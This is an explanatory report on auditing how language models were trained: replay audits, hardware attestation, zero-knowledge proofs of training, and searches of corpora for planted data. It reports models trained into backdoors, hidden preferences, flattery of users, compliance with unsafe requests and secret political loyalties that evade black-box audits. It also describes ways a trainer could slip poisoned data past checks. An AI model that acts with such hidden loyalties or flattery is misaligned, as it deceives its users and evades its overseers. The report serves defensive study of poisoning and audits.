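Gensyn hashed Open-1B's full state at every step, which was slow. Liu and Sharma use a faster way to commit to the weights. They multiply each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q, which has far fewer columns than θ, and hash the product, θQ.

Suppose a row of θ has four weights and Q has two columns, so the product has two numbers for that row. Changing any one or two of the weights changes at least one of these numbers, so a cheat must alter at least three weights, in the right proportions, to leave both unchanged. In general, if Q has l columns, a cheat must alter more than l weights in every row they change to go undetected.

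The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next. This stops a trainer from replacing the weights between two steps, which was the hardest swap to catch in Open-1B's audit. The trainer would have to present the swap as a training step, though the prover would catch it only if it checked that step. The verifier can also tie the released file to the run by applying Q to the downloaded model and looking for the result in the record.

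During a replay, the prover compares the projection, all the running averages and one randomly chosen weight. Undeclared text in a batch normally changes the running averages, so replaying that step should expose it. The guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly, leaves the averages alone and hides the edit from the projection. If p is the share of steps checked and g is the share of weights altered, the guaranteed chance of catching the edit is about p · g. With p = 1% and g = 0.1%, that is 1 in 100,000.

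Such an edit may be hard to make in practice. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for one in a model with 100 million parameters. The projection still detected every edit they report, and trying to avoid detection made it harder to change the model's answers without damaging its ordinary output.

#### Looking up a text

The prover hashes each batch twice. One hash covers the whole batch. The other is a rolling hash, which the prover calculates for every run of L consecutive tokens:

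h = (x₁·aᴸ⁻¹ + x₂·aᴸ⁻² + … + x_L) mod p,

where x₁ to x_L are the token numbers, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. A verifier can calculate the same values for a passage and search for them in the record. If the record is sound, the absence of a value shows that no batch contained that exact run of tokens. A paraphrase would still escape the search.

Liu and Sharma certify exclusion claims in general only when the training data is open. When only the model's weights are published, they offer the narrower assurance that the trainer did not train on the evaluation questions. A verifier can also check open data for paraphrases.

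#### Results and the program they depend on

The tests covered language models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two H100 chips with 1% of steps checked, the system made each step take at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. In the set-up that produced these figures, much of the copying happens while the chips are exchanging data anyway. The team measured them over 100 million tokens, one four-thousandth of the number used to train Open-1B.

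At the same rate of checking, the system almost always detected when training text had been replaced, added or removed in amounts that earlier studies had found were enough for poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread these changes evenly over the run. By the usual sampling formula, a trainer who put all the undeclared text into one step would escape detection 99% of the time.

The attestor is the larger concern. The formal proofs assume a cryptographically secure way to vouch for it, such as a zero-knowledge proof, but the fast version that Liu and Sharma timed uses an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or modify this program. Some of the recording code also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and they describe their protection against tampering there as best effort.

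They gave the software to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a valid record, which it failed to do in eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the software is secure, since a determined trainer could spend months trying. For now, the fast version seems better suited to catching careless trainers and ordinary cheating than to stopping a skilled attacker who controls the machine.

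The record also doesn't cover how the starting weights were produced. Every entry can be correct even if undeclared data had already influenced those weights. In pretraining, a project can deal with this by generating the starting weights from a seed, but a fine-tuned model also needs a record for its base model.

### Auditing fine-tuning with ReplayAudit

An independent auditor can do the replaying instead, which removes the need to trust a program on the trainer's machine. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed such a procedure for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the base model unchanged. The audit goes as follows:

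1. The customer and the provider fix the base model, dataset and settings, and publish their hashes.
2. The provider commits to a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. When training ends, the provider seals the record by publishing hashes that cover all of it.
4. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which steps the auditor will check.
5. The auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the steps up to the chosen one, and compares the results bit for bit.

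The last step works because the provider runs training in a deterministic mode. The team replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on matching hardware and software, and every one gave identical results. Of these steps, 900 were on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 900 on a Llama model with 8 billion, and 300 on a Qwen model with 14 billion.

At 7 billion parameters, the system made training 13.4% to 49.9% slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. The deterministic mode caused almost all of this, and hashing and saving the record added less than 1%. The total slowdown is far smaller than Open-1B's, but the auditor needs the same type of chip as the provider.

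For a full trial, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there, before reaching step 51, after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. When the team sent the auditor directly to steps 19 and 51, it rejected both.

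Xia and colleagues also tried to save work by checking a larger share of the steps with unusual reported losses or update sizes. In three 200-step runs with the learning rate secretly raised at five steps each, 9 of the 15 altered steps were among the most unusual 15%. Only 1 of 15 skipped updates ranked that high. For a smaller model, the approach cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates but raised it by 38% with skipped updates. The team set the number of checks using its knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider can also smooth the reported figures, and a poisoned example in ordinary prose may not look unusual.

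For fine-tuning on this scale, a verifier may be able to replay every step instead of sampling. With 32 examples per step, the batch size in the team's main tests, a dataset of 100,000 examples takes 3,125 steps. At about 3.6 seconds per step, the replay speed measured for the 7-billion-parameter model, one chip could repeat the entire run in a little over three hours. A full replay would catch even 50 poisoned examples packed into two steps, as long as they were not in the declared dataset.

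The prototype implements only part of the design. It drew its random numbers locally instead of from a public source, and it checked the hash of each batch without proving that the batch came from the agreed dataset. If the dataset is published, a verifier could compare the batches with it directly. The team did not test undeclared training examples in a live run, although an exact replay of the affected step should reveal them. The method also assumes that the auditor and the provider don't collude.

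### What to record from the first step

A community project that wants outsiders to be able to make these checks has to start recording before it trains.

| When | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | Root hash of the corpus, the seed derived from it, hashes of the starting weights and code, all settings, software versions and chip types | A verifier can detect later changes to the declared recipe |
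| At every step | Hash of the batch, commitment to the weights and running averages, any skipped update or changed setting | A verifier can find the step where a replay first differs |
| At regular intervals | Full checkpoint, including running averages, random-number state, learning-rate schedule and position in the data | A replay can start there |
| At the end | Root hash of the whole record and hash of the released weights | The trainer can't alter the record after learning which steps a verifier will check |

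The project should publish each commitment as it makes it, in a log that it can't edit, such as Sigstore's public log. A hash first published after training can't show which corpus existed beforehand.

*OVIG* (2026) describes the interval between checkpoints as a trade-off between how precisely a replay can locate a problem and how much evidence the trainer has to store. Open-1B's checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes.

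*SciCheck* (2026) proposes a way to store less. After each pass through the data, the trainer hashes that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree, publishes the root, keeps only the segments chosen for checking, and deletes the rest. Pretraining often goes through most of its data only once, so a project would have to do this over shorter stretches of training. Later verifiers also could not choose their own segments, because the other checkpoints would be gone.

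Post-training needs to be recorded and checked the same way, with each stage starting from the last entry in the previous stage's record. For reinforcement learning, the project would also have to save the text the model generated.

A verifier can recover only part of this evidence for models that already exist. Choi and colleagues tested for traces of recent batches in Pythia, whose makers had published its checkpoints and data order. A verifier could try the same test on Olmo 3, but it would not rule out a small amount of undeclared text. The makers would have to train again to produce a sealed record, and that record would be for a different model.

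A project that can't publish all its data can still commit to it. Under Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer can publish only hashes at first and hand over the data for particular steps when a verifier asks. The verifier still has to see that data, which some owners of private or licensed text won't allow.

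## Proving claims about data that cannot be published

Outsiders can audit Open-1B because anyone can download its corpus. But a hospital can't publish its patients' notes, and a newspaper that licenses its archive to a trainer may forbid the trainer to share it.

A commitment made of plain hashes may reveal too much about a corpus that can't be published. If a document is a form letter with one of a thousand names in it, anyone can hash all thousand versions and see which one matches. The trainer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) say that a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the text from it, and binding, so that the trainer can't later swap in a different text.

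The trainer then has to show that the weights came from the committed text without revealing it. The trainer can do this with an attestation from a protected chip used for the training, or with a mathematical proof.

### Training inside a protected chip

Some processors and GPUs have a protected area, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that such a system can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, while keeping the input secret. For training, the chain of trust would run as follows:

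1. The chip maker puts a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip hashes the training program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program hashes the starting weights, the settings and every document it reads. It then trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with these hashes. The signed statement is an attestation.
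5. The verifier checks the attestation against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against the chip maker's public key. The verifier also makes sure that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate.
6. The verifier compiles the published training program and compares its hash with the measurement, then compares the downloaded weights with the hash in the attestation.

An attestation of this kind covers every step, so a trainer can't hide a false step by relying on some going unchecked. The arithmetic doesn't have to be bitwise reproducible, because nobody repeats it. A project could instead put only a small component in the enclave, such as the one that signs the record in Training Witnesses.

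A large run needs more than one protected GPU. Each GPU has to prove its identity to the program that controls the run, and the connections between GPUs need protection too. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU Gensyn used, has a protected mode.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) tested a more limited arrangement. They put the software that selects training examples and supervises fine-tuning inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, using Intel or ARM technology. This made training 3% to 6% slower. But the activations and gradients, the intermediate results of training, stayed outside the enclave, so the figure doesn't show how much protecting a whole run on GPUs would slow training. The enclave could certify the settings and the selection of examples, but not the arithmetic that changed the weights.

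The verifier still has to trust the chip maker, which could certify a false chip or let its keys leak. A hidden flaw in the training program is also a risk, because the attestation would still be valid.

Researchers have broken several generations of enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others use equipment attached to the machine's memory. The most damaging result is a stolen signing key, which would let a trainer sign an attestation for a run that never happened. The attestation would pass verification until the hardware maker discovered the theft and withdrew the certificate.

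Companies often use enclaves to protect their data from a cloud provider's staff. Here the potential attacker is the trainer, and a trainer who owns the machine has all the physical access an attack could require. Renting the machine from a cloud provider would reduce this risk, unless the provider and the trainer collude.

### Turning a training step into equations

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A trainer can produce one for a true statement but has only a negligible chance of producing one for a false statement. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, but the verifier doesn't have to trust any chip.

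The trainer first writes the training step as equations. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w · x for an input x, and the correct answer is t. With the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1/16, one training step is

- y = w · x
- e = y − t
- g = 2 · e · x
- 16 · (w − w′) = g

where y is the prediction, e is the error, g is the gradient and w′ is the new weight. If w = 3, x = 2 and t = 10, then y = 6, e = −4, g = −16 and w′ = 4. The trainer commits to all seven numbers and proves that they satisfy the four equations. The verifier sees only the commitments and the proof. If the trainer had secretly used t = 12, the new weight would be 4.5, and the trainer couldn't prove that this weight followed from the committed t. The proof of the next step begins with the same commitment to w′, which links the two steps.

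Real networks also use functions that aren't sums or products. One of them is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer commit to the absolute value a of each input z, and to a number s that is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Then

z = a · (2s − 1) and ReLU(z) = a · s.

For z = −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the equations correctly give −3 and 0. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, for which the trainer usually proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

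A large model needs too many equations for a verifier to check one at a time. Most of them come from matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the trainer replies with a short formula, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of about a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds. The trainer can also derive the random numbers by hashing the earlier messages, which produces a proof that anyone can check later.

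### What researchers have proved so far

Sun and colleagues proved full training steps for an eight-layer network with about 10 million parameters. Each step used a batch of 64 small images, and the proof took less than a second. The verifier knows the network's design, the number of steps and the learning rates, but not the images or the weights. Because every layer and every step involves the same kinds of equations, the trainer can stack them and prove many at once.

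Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves full training steps and combines the proofs of successive steps into one short proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million parameters. Checking the proof takes 130 milliseconds. The two networks are about the same size, so the gap between one second and 15 minutes shows how much proving time depends on the type of network and the proof system.

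Proofs for language models have mostly covered LoRA fine-tuning, in which only a small adapter changes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single fine-tuning steps on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, including the passes through the frozen base model and the update to the adapter. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds and filled 136 to 233 megabytes.

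Excluding the time for commitments, 100,000 examples at 122 seconds each would take 141 days on one chip. At the speed measured for ReplayAudit, exact replay of a dataset that size would take a little over three hours with a larger model.

Liao and colleagues report that checking a proof takes less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, later ran its software, now called VeriLoRA, and found that checking took 14% to 31% as long as proving. At that rate, checking a 2,048-token step on a 13-billion-parameter model, which took 327 seconds to prove, would take at least 46 seconds. Checking time matters if thousands of people are supposed to check the proofs themselves.

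Akgül and colleagues come closest to what a verifier of private fine-tuning data would want, because their scheme ties each update to a committed dataset:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to a Merkle tree of the examples, each with its source, licence and a record of how it was processed. The trainer also publishes hashes of the starting weights and the settings.
2. For each step, the trainer selects examples with a public seed, or keeps the selection secret and proves that every example is in the tree.
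3. The trainer proves that the step used those examples and followed the declared settings.
4. Software combines the proofs of all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks this single proof against the published hashes and the released weights.

The team reports that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on adapter size. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than 200 milliseconds. Keeping the selection secret added 6.4% to the proving time.

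These figures are hard to judge. The speed means little without the size of the base model, which Xia and colleagues list as not reported. With the stated batch size of 64, the scheme would be more than 400 times faster per example than zkLoRA was on its smallest model. At that batch size, one pass over the stated 200,000 examples would take 3,125 steps, but the team describes its proof for one pass as covering 10,000 steps.

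The scheme also accepts small errors in each weight, because the proofs round numbers and approximate some functions. Fang and colleagues exploited a similar tolerance to forge proof-of-learning records. A trainer might be able to nudge the weights within the permitted error at every step, and the team's tests of altered settings don't rule this out.

| System | Model | What the trainer proves | Proving time |
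|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | Network with 10 million parameters | Full training steps on batches of 64 images | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | Full training steps, combined into one proof | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | LoRA steps with one example | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus commitments |
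| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Size not reported | A LoRA run on a committed dataset | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA, measured in 2026 (Xia and colleagues) | Language model, 13 billion parameters | A LoRA step with 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 41 to 131 seconds per text |

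### From one small step to a full pretraining run

The run that Donaghy and colleagues published makes a useful target, with 80,957 steps, 1.61 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. At one second per step, the time that zkDL needed at most, proving that many steps would take 22.5 hours. But zkDL's network was much smaller:

- Open-1B has about 160 times as many parameters, which raises 22.5 hours to about 150 days.
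- A typical step used 4.7 million tokens instead of 64 images. If a token takes as much work as an image, that is another factor of about 74,000, and the total comes to roughly 30,000 years on one GPU.

With Kaizen's 882 seconds, the steps alone would take 2.3 years, before any allowance for the larger model and batches.

This simple scaling probably overestimates the proving time. With sumcheck, the work of proving a matrix multiplication grows with the number of entries in the matrices, which rises more slowly than the number of multiplications. The 2026 measurement of VeriLoRA, 0.16 seconds per token for 13 billion parameters, is a better guide because it comes from a large language model. Scaled down to 1.61 billion parameters, this is about 0.02 seconds per token, or 250 years for 400 billion tokens on one A100.

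Proving full training would take longer than this, because the trainer would have to prove how every weight changed, not just those in a small adapter. Committing to the new weights after each step would add only about 200 days at the speed Liang and colleagues measured. The other calculations for updating all the weights would probably add more.

At $2 per chip-hour, 250 years of proving would cost $4.4 million, about 100 times the $42,000 cost of replaying all of Open-1B. A verifier who is allowed to see the data therefore has little reason to ask for a proof.

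The time needed may fall quickly, though. Xia and colleagues cite an older system that took about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model. The company Attestable has since proved the output of Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from Google, at 53 tokens per second on one H100. Per parameter, that is nearly 50 times faster, although some of the gain comes from the newer chip. Neither system proves training, but if proofs of training sped up by the same factor, 250 years would become about five.

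Proof systems work with whole numbers, and Xia and colleagues point out that proofs are easier for a model whose arithmetic already uses them. Open-1B's main layers use 8-bit whole numbers, so proofs about its training may be easier than proofs about ordinary training.

### Why a certified score doesn't show the training data

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving every step by proving only something about the finished model. Their zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, works as follows:

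1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, which the trainer has not seen before.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the reported score.

The trainer can't tune the model to the test, because the weights are fixed before the texts arrive. The amount of computation needed for the proof also doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimated total proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. They added up separate benchmarks of the model's main operations, run on made-up numbers, so these are not times for a complete proof of a real model.

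The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the statement being proved is

v = L(f_θ(S)),

where θ is the weights, f is the model, S is the auditor's texts, L is the chosen measure and v is the score. The training data doesn't appear in it. Two models trained on different corpora can both score within the accepted range, even if one of them trained on 250 poisoned documents.

The auditor could choose a single suspicious document as S and treat a low loss as a sign that the model had trained on it. This is ordinary membership inference, and the proof would guarantee only that the trainer reported the loss correctly. Liang and colleagues write that a certificate should not be read as a broader guarantee of a model's provenance.

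For an open-weight model, the certificate adds almost nothing, since anyone can download the weights and calculate the score. It is more useful when a company keeps its weights secret.

### Data that nobody outside has read

An attestation or a proof of training can support a completeness claim even when the verifier knows the declared data D only as a hash. But the check passes even if D contains 250 poisoned documents.

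The commitment also has to come before training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides proofs of training for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees. Its definition requires only that the trainer know a dataset that produces the model. That alone doesn't stop a trainer from constructing such a dataset afterwards. A dated commitment and a random seed derived from the data, as Choi and colleagues proposed, would make that much harder.

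A trainer can prove some facts about hidden data. In the scheme by Akgül and colleagues, the verifier can check, without seeing any examples, that no more than 5% of those in each pass carry a "medical" label. But the trainer supplies the labels, so the proof would still be valid if a planted document were labelled as general text.

Signatures from data owners could replace some of this trust. If a newspaper signed its archive before handing it over, a program in an enclave could check the signature and attest that the text came from the newspaper. Allen and colleagues point out that such checks can confirm where data came from, but not that it is correct.

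Trainers also filter the text and convert it to tokens before training. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that existing systems could not fully verify this stage and that nobody had built a verifiable pipeline from raw data to finished model. A proof that starts with the token files would miss anything added while the trainer prepared them.

Although the proof reveals nothing about the documents, publishing the model's weights can expose some of the text, because a model may repeat passages it has memorized. An owner who can't accept that risk needs to leave the text out of training or keep the weights private.

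An enclave could let a verifier look for covert influence without reading the corpus. The verifier and the data's owner would agree on a search program, such as one that counts documents praising a particular company, and the enclave would run it on the committed text and release only the count. The owner would have to inspect the program first, since a badly chosen search could leak the text a little at a time. The verifier would have to decide in advance what to search for, and could not follow up a strange result by reading the documents behind it.

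## Searching a published corpus for covert influence

When a corpus is public, a verifier can read the documents behind a strange result. If a full replay has also shown that the trainer used only the published documents, any planted text is among them, but there may be hundreds of millions of them. How to search depends on whether the verifier starts with a suspicious phrase, a suspicious answer from the model, a description of some harmful behaviour, or nothing.

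### Searching for a phrase

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that counts how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Take a corpus of five words, "the cat saw the dog". A suffix is the text from one word to the end, and the five suffixes in alphabetical order are:

1. cat saw the dog
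2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

All occurrences of "the" are now in one block, entries 4 and 5. The software finds the two ends of the block, and the distance between them gives the count. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 41 comparisons are enough to find one end among 1.4 trillion tokens.

The index takes up 7 bytes per token, so an index of the 450 billion tokens that Gensyn published for Open-1B would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. One server with 128 processor cores built the index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days. Counting a phrase in it took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version meant for petabyte-size corpora.

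Exact-text search is the right tool for a verifier who already suspects a particular trigger phrase or slogan. Queries can combine several phrases, for example to find documents that mention both a company and its rival. If a search finds nothing, that exact wording is not in the corpus, but a paraphrase could be. The software also can't identify which phrases to search for. A phrase that occurs 250 times in trillions of tokens is not unusual in itself.

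### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

A verifier who has seen the model give a strange answer can use the answer as the search term. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built this into the website where people try out Ai2's models. After the model answers, the software does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
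2. It keeps the most unusual ones. To measure this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and a low product means a long stretch or rare words. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

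For the largest OLMo 2 model, the software searches the data from all stages of training, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Searching the data for one answer took about 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of fast disks and no GPU. The answers were 458 tokens long on average.

The team warns that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The method also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer code passages with renamed variables, because each new name breaks the match.

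A verifier looking for a backdoor has no strange answer to trace until someone happens to use the trigger. The text that causes a behaviour may also look nothing like that behaviour. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples that made a model answer one user in German contained no German, so tracing the German answers would not have led to them.

### Having a model read the documents

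A language model can classify documents by meaning, so it can be used to search for a kind of harm instead of a particular wording. Rosser and Lee tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), using a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment in 18.7% of test answers. Rosser and Lee then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score every example and removed the 6,000 with the highest scores. The removed examples included 97.3% of the risky advice, and a model trained on the rest gave no misaligned answers.

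The 6,000 also included 163 ordinary conversations, a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. At these rates, a post-training set of 100,000 examples with 250 planted ones would produce about 243 correct flags and 2,700 false ones. Reading them all would take about 50 hours at a minute each. For Open-1B's 332 million documents, the same false-alarm rate would produce 9 million false flags. A real search would probably do worse, because the team knew how many bad examples to remove and the advice was openly bad.

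In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies how language models work internally, paid $500 to have OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini read 378,000 preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. At that price per item, reading Open-1B's corpus would cost about $440,000, roughly ten times as much as replaying the whole training run. Running a cheap classifier first would save most of this. Casper and colleagues cite a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the training compute of the model whose data it filtered, although it also removed many harmless documents.

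Some harmful data contains nothing that a reader would recognise as harmful. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), checks based on keywords and on meaning predicted none of the hidden preferences that models learned in fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which uses the model itself, predicted that one preference would appear in 23.2% of cases, and after training it appeared in 63.4%. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that testers using this kind of method must know which behaviour to ask about. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

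### Estimating which examples caused a behaviour

Attribution methods start from a behaviour and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would test this directly, but would take far too much computation. Gradient-based methods instead calculate how each example would change the weights and whether that change would strengthen the behaviour. Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider these methods too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, so verifiers can mainly use them on post-training data.

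Goodfire's cheaper method compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Let h(y) be the average activations for a response y. The method calculates

- b = h(answer after preference training) − h(answer before it), averaged over prompts that show the behaviour
- d = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response), for one training pair
- score = (b · d) / (|b| · |d|)

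The score lies between −1 and 1. A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction it actually changed.

Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 7B. During preference training, the model had started complying with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire removed the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the set, and retrained. Harmful answers fell by 63%, more than with a gradient-based method or the GPT-5-mini ranking. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Scoring the whole set cost about $30, excluding the work of building the comparison vector b, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method.

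Rosser and Lee had much less success with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned its pretrained model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of Ai2's post-training sets, and chose seven behaviours that this produced, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. For most behaviours, this was no more effective than removing examples at random. Refusing harmful requests was the one clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the "feelings are valid" pattern, yet removing a well-chosen 10% did not make the model say it less. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

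They suspect that the pretrained model already had most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that training on almost any assistant data brings it out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. They used a small sample and a light form of fine-tuning, so full post-training may give different results. A planted behaviour is probably closer to the financial-advice test, where the model learned something new from a distinct group of examples. But if someone planted text in pretraining to shape the persona, searching the post-training set would not find the cause.

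A verifier who counts suspicious documents may also make the opposite mistake and blame text that had little effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found political content in 1.7% to 3.7% of sampled OLMo post-training data, but none of the changes its method detected in the weights corresponded to that content. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a method for attributing behaviour to pretraining data, treats its scores as approximations and recommends reporting their uncertainty and using negative controls. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim.

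### Predicting what preference data will teach

All the methods so far need a suspicion to start from. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to search without one. The team, mostly Goodfire researchers, studied the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's instruction-following models. As Ettinger and colleagues describe, Ai2 had combined several kinds of pairs and adjusted them to discourage long-winded answers. The study therefore tests whether outsiders can find influence that nobody planted and that careful developers missed.

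Most of the experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's post-training data. The team made its predictions before preference training, as follows:

1. Run both responses of each pair through the model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into about 65,000 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. Sort the features that tend to occur together into groups. There were 814.
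3. Sort the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response was preferred. This gave 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs.
4. For each pair, take the share of a feature group that appears only in the preferred response and subtract the share that appears only in the rejected one. Call this u.
5. For each combination of a pair group and a feature group, calculate Δ = (average u inside the pair group) − (average u outside it).
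6. Discard results that change sign between two halves of the data, rank the rest, and read the examples behind them.

Suppose ten features relate to refusal. In one pair, one of these features appears only in the preferred response and six appear only in the rejected one, so u is −0.5. If u averages −0.5 in one group of pairs and −0.1 elsewhere, Δ is −0.4. The team would predict that training makes the model refuse less on that group's topics.

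The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much concepts had changed after training (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. Some of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

The analysis pointed to pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed that preference training had made the model more compliant. The same happened with two Olmo models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on an older Ai2 preference set. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the study, describes one of the responsible pairs, in which the user set up a fictional world without ethics and asked the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer in some substance. The preferred response played along, and the rejected one refused.

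The team also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. One group of pairs asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, so the trained model readily wrote such stories. The team also found that the model had begun to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed.

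The fixes worked unevenly. The best was reward shaping, which replaces the training reward r with

r′ = r − λ · s,

where s measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. On the safety problem, it was the only fix that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the gain in general ability. For four narrower behaviours, including the fan fiction and the physics flattery, the best available fix reduced the problem on average. The reduction was statistically reliable only for a habit of inventing web links on sensitive topics, and even there it was partial. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not stop preference training from encouraging such stories. The team later found a much larger group of them in the data from an earlier stage of post-training.

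A high R² does not show that the method would find a small planted set. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits, such as constantly mentioning goblins, by altering about 5% of the data, or 13,680 preference pairs and 87,000 earlier training examples. By comparison, 50 to 90 examples were enough for a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. They also specified which trait the fixes should suppress. Fifty planted pairs could go unnoticed in a group of 400, and the model may have no feature for a meaningless trigger phrase. Goodfire sells software based on this work, so independent tests would be useful. Anyone can start by browsing the results in Goodfire's public viewer.

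### Looking for a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) measured how much access to the training data helps an auditor. The audited models secretly favoured one politician and encouraged extreme acts on that politician's behalf, but only with certain users. The auditors could talk to the models but not inspect the weights. They used five techniques with fixed prompts, including direct questions and half-written answers for the models to complete.

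| What the auditors knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and which users set off the behaviour | 0% |
| That loyalties exist and who the politician was, but not which users | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

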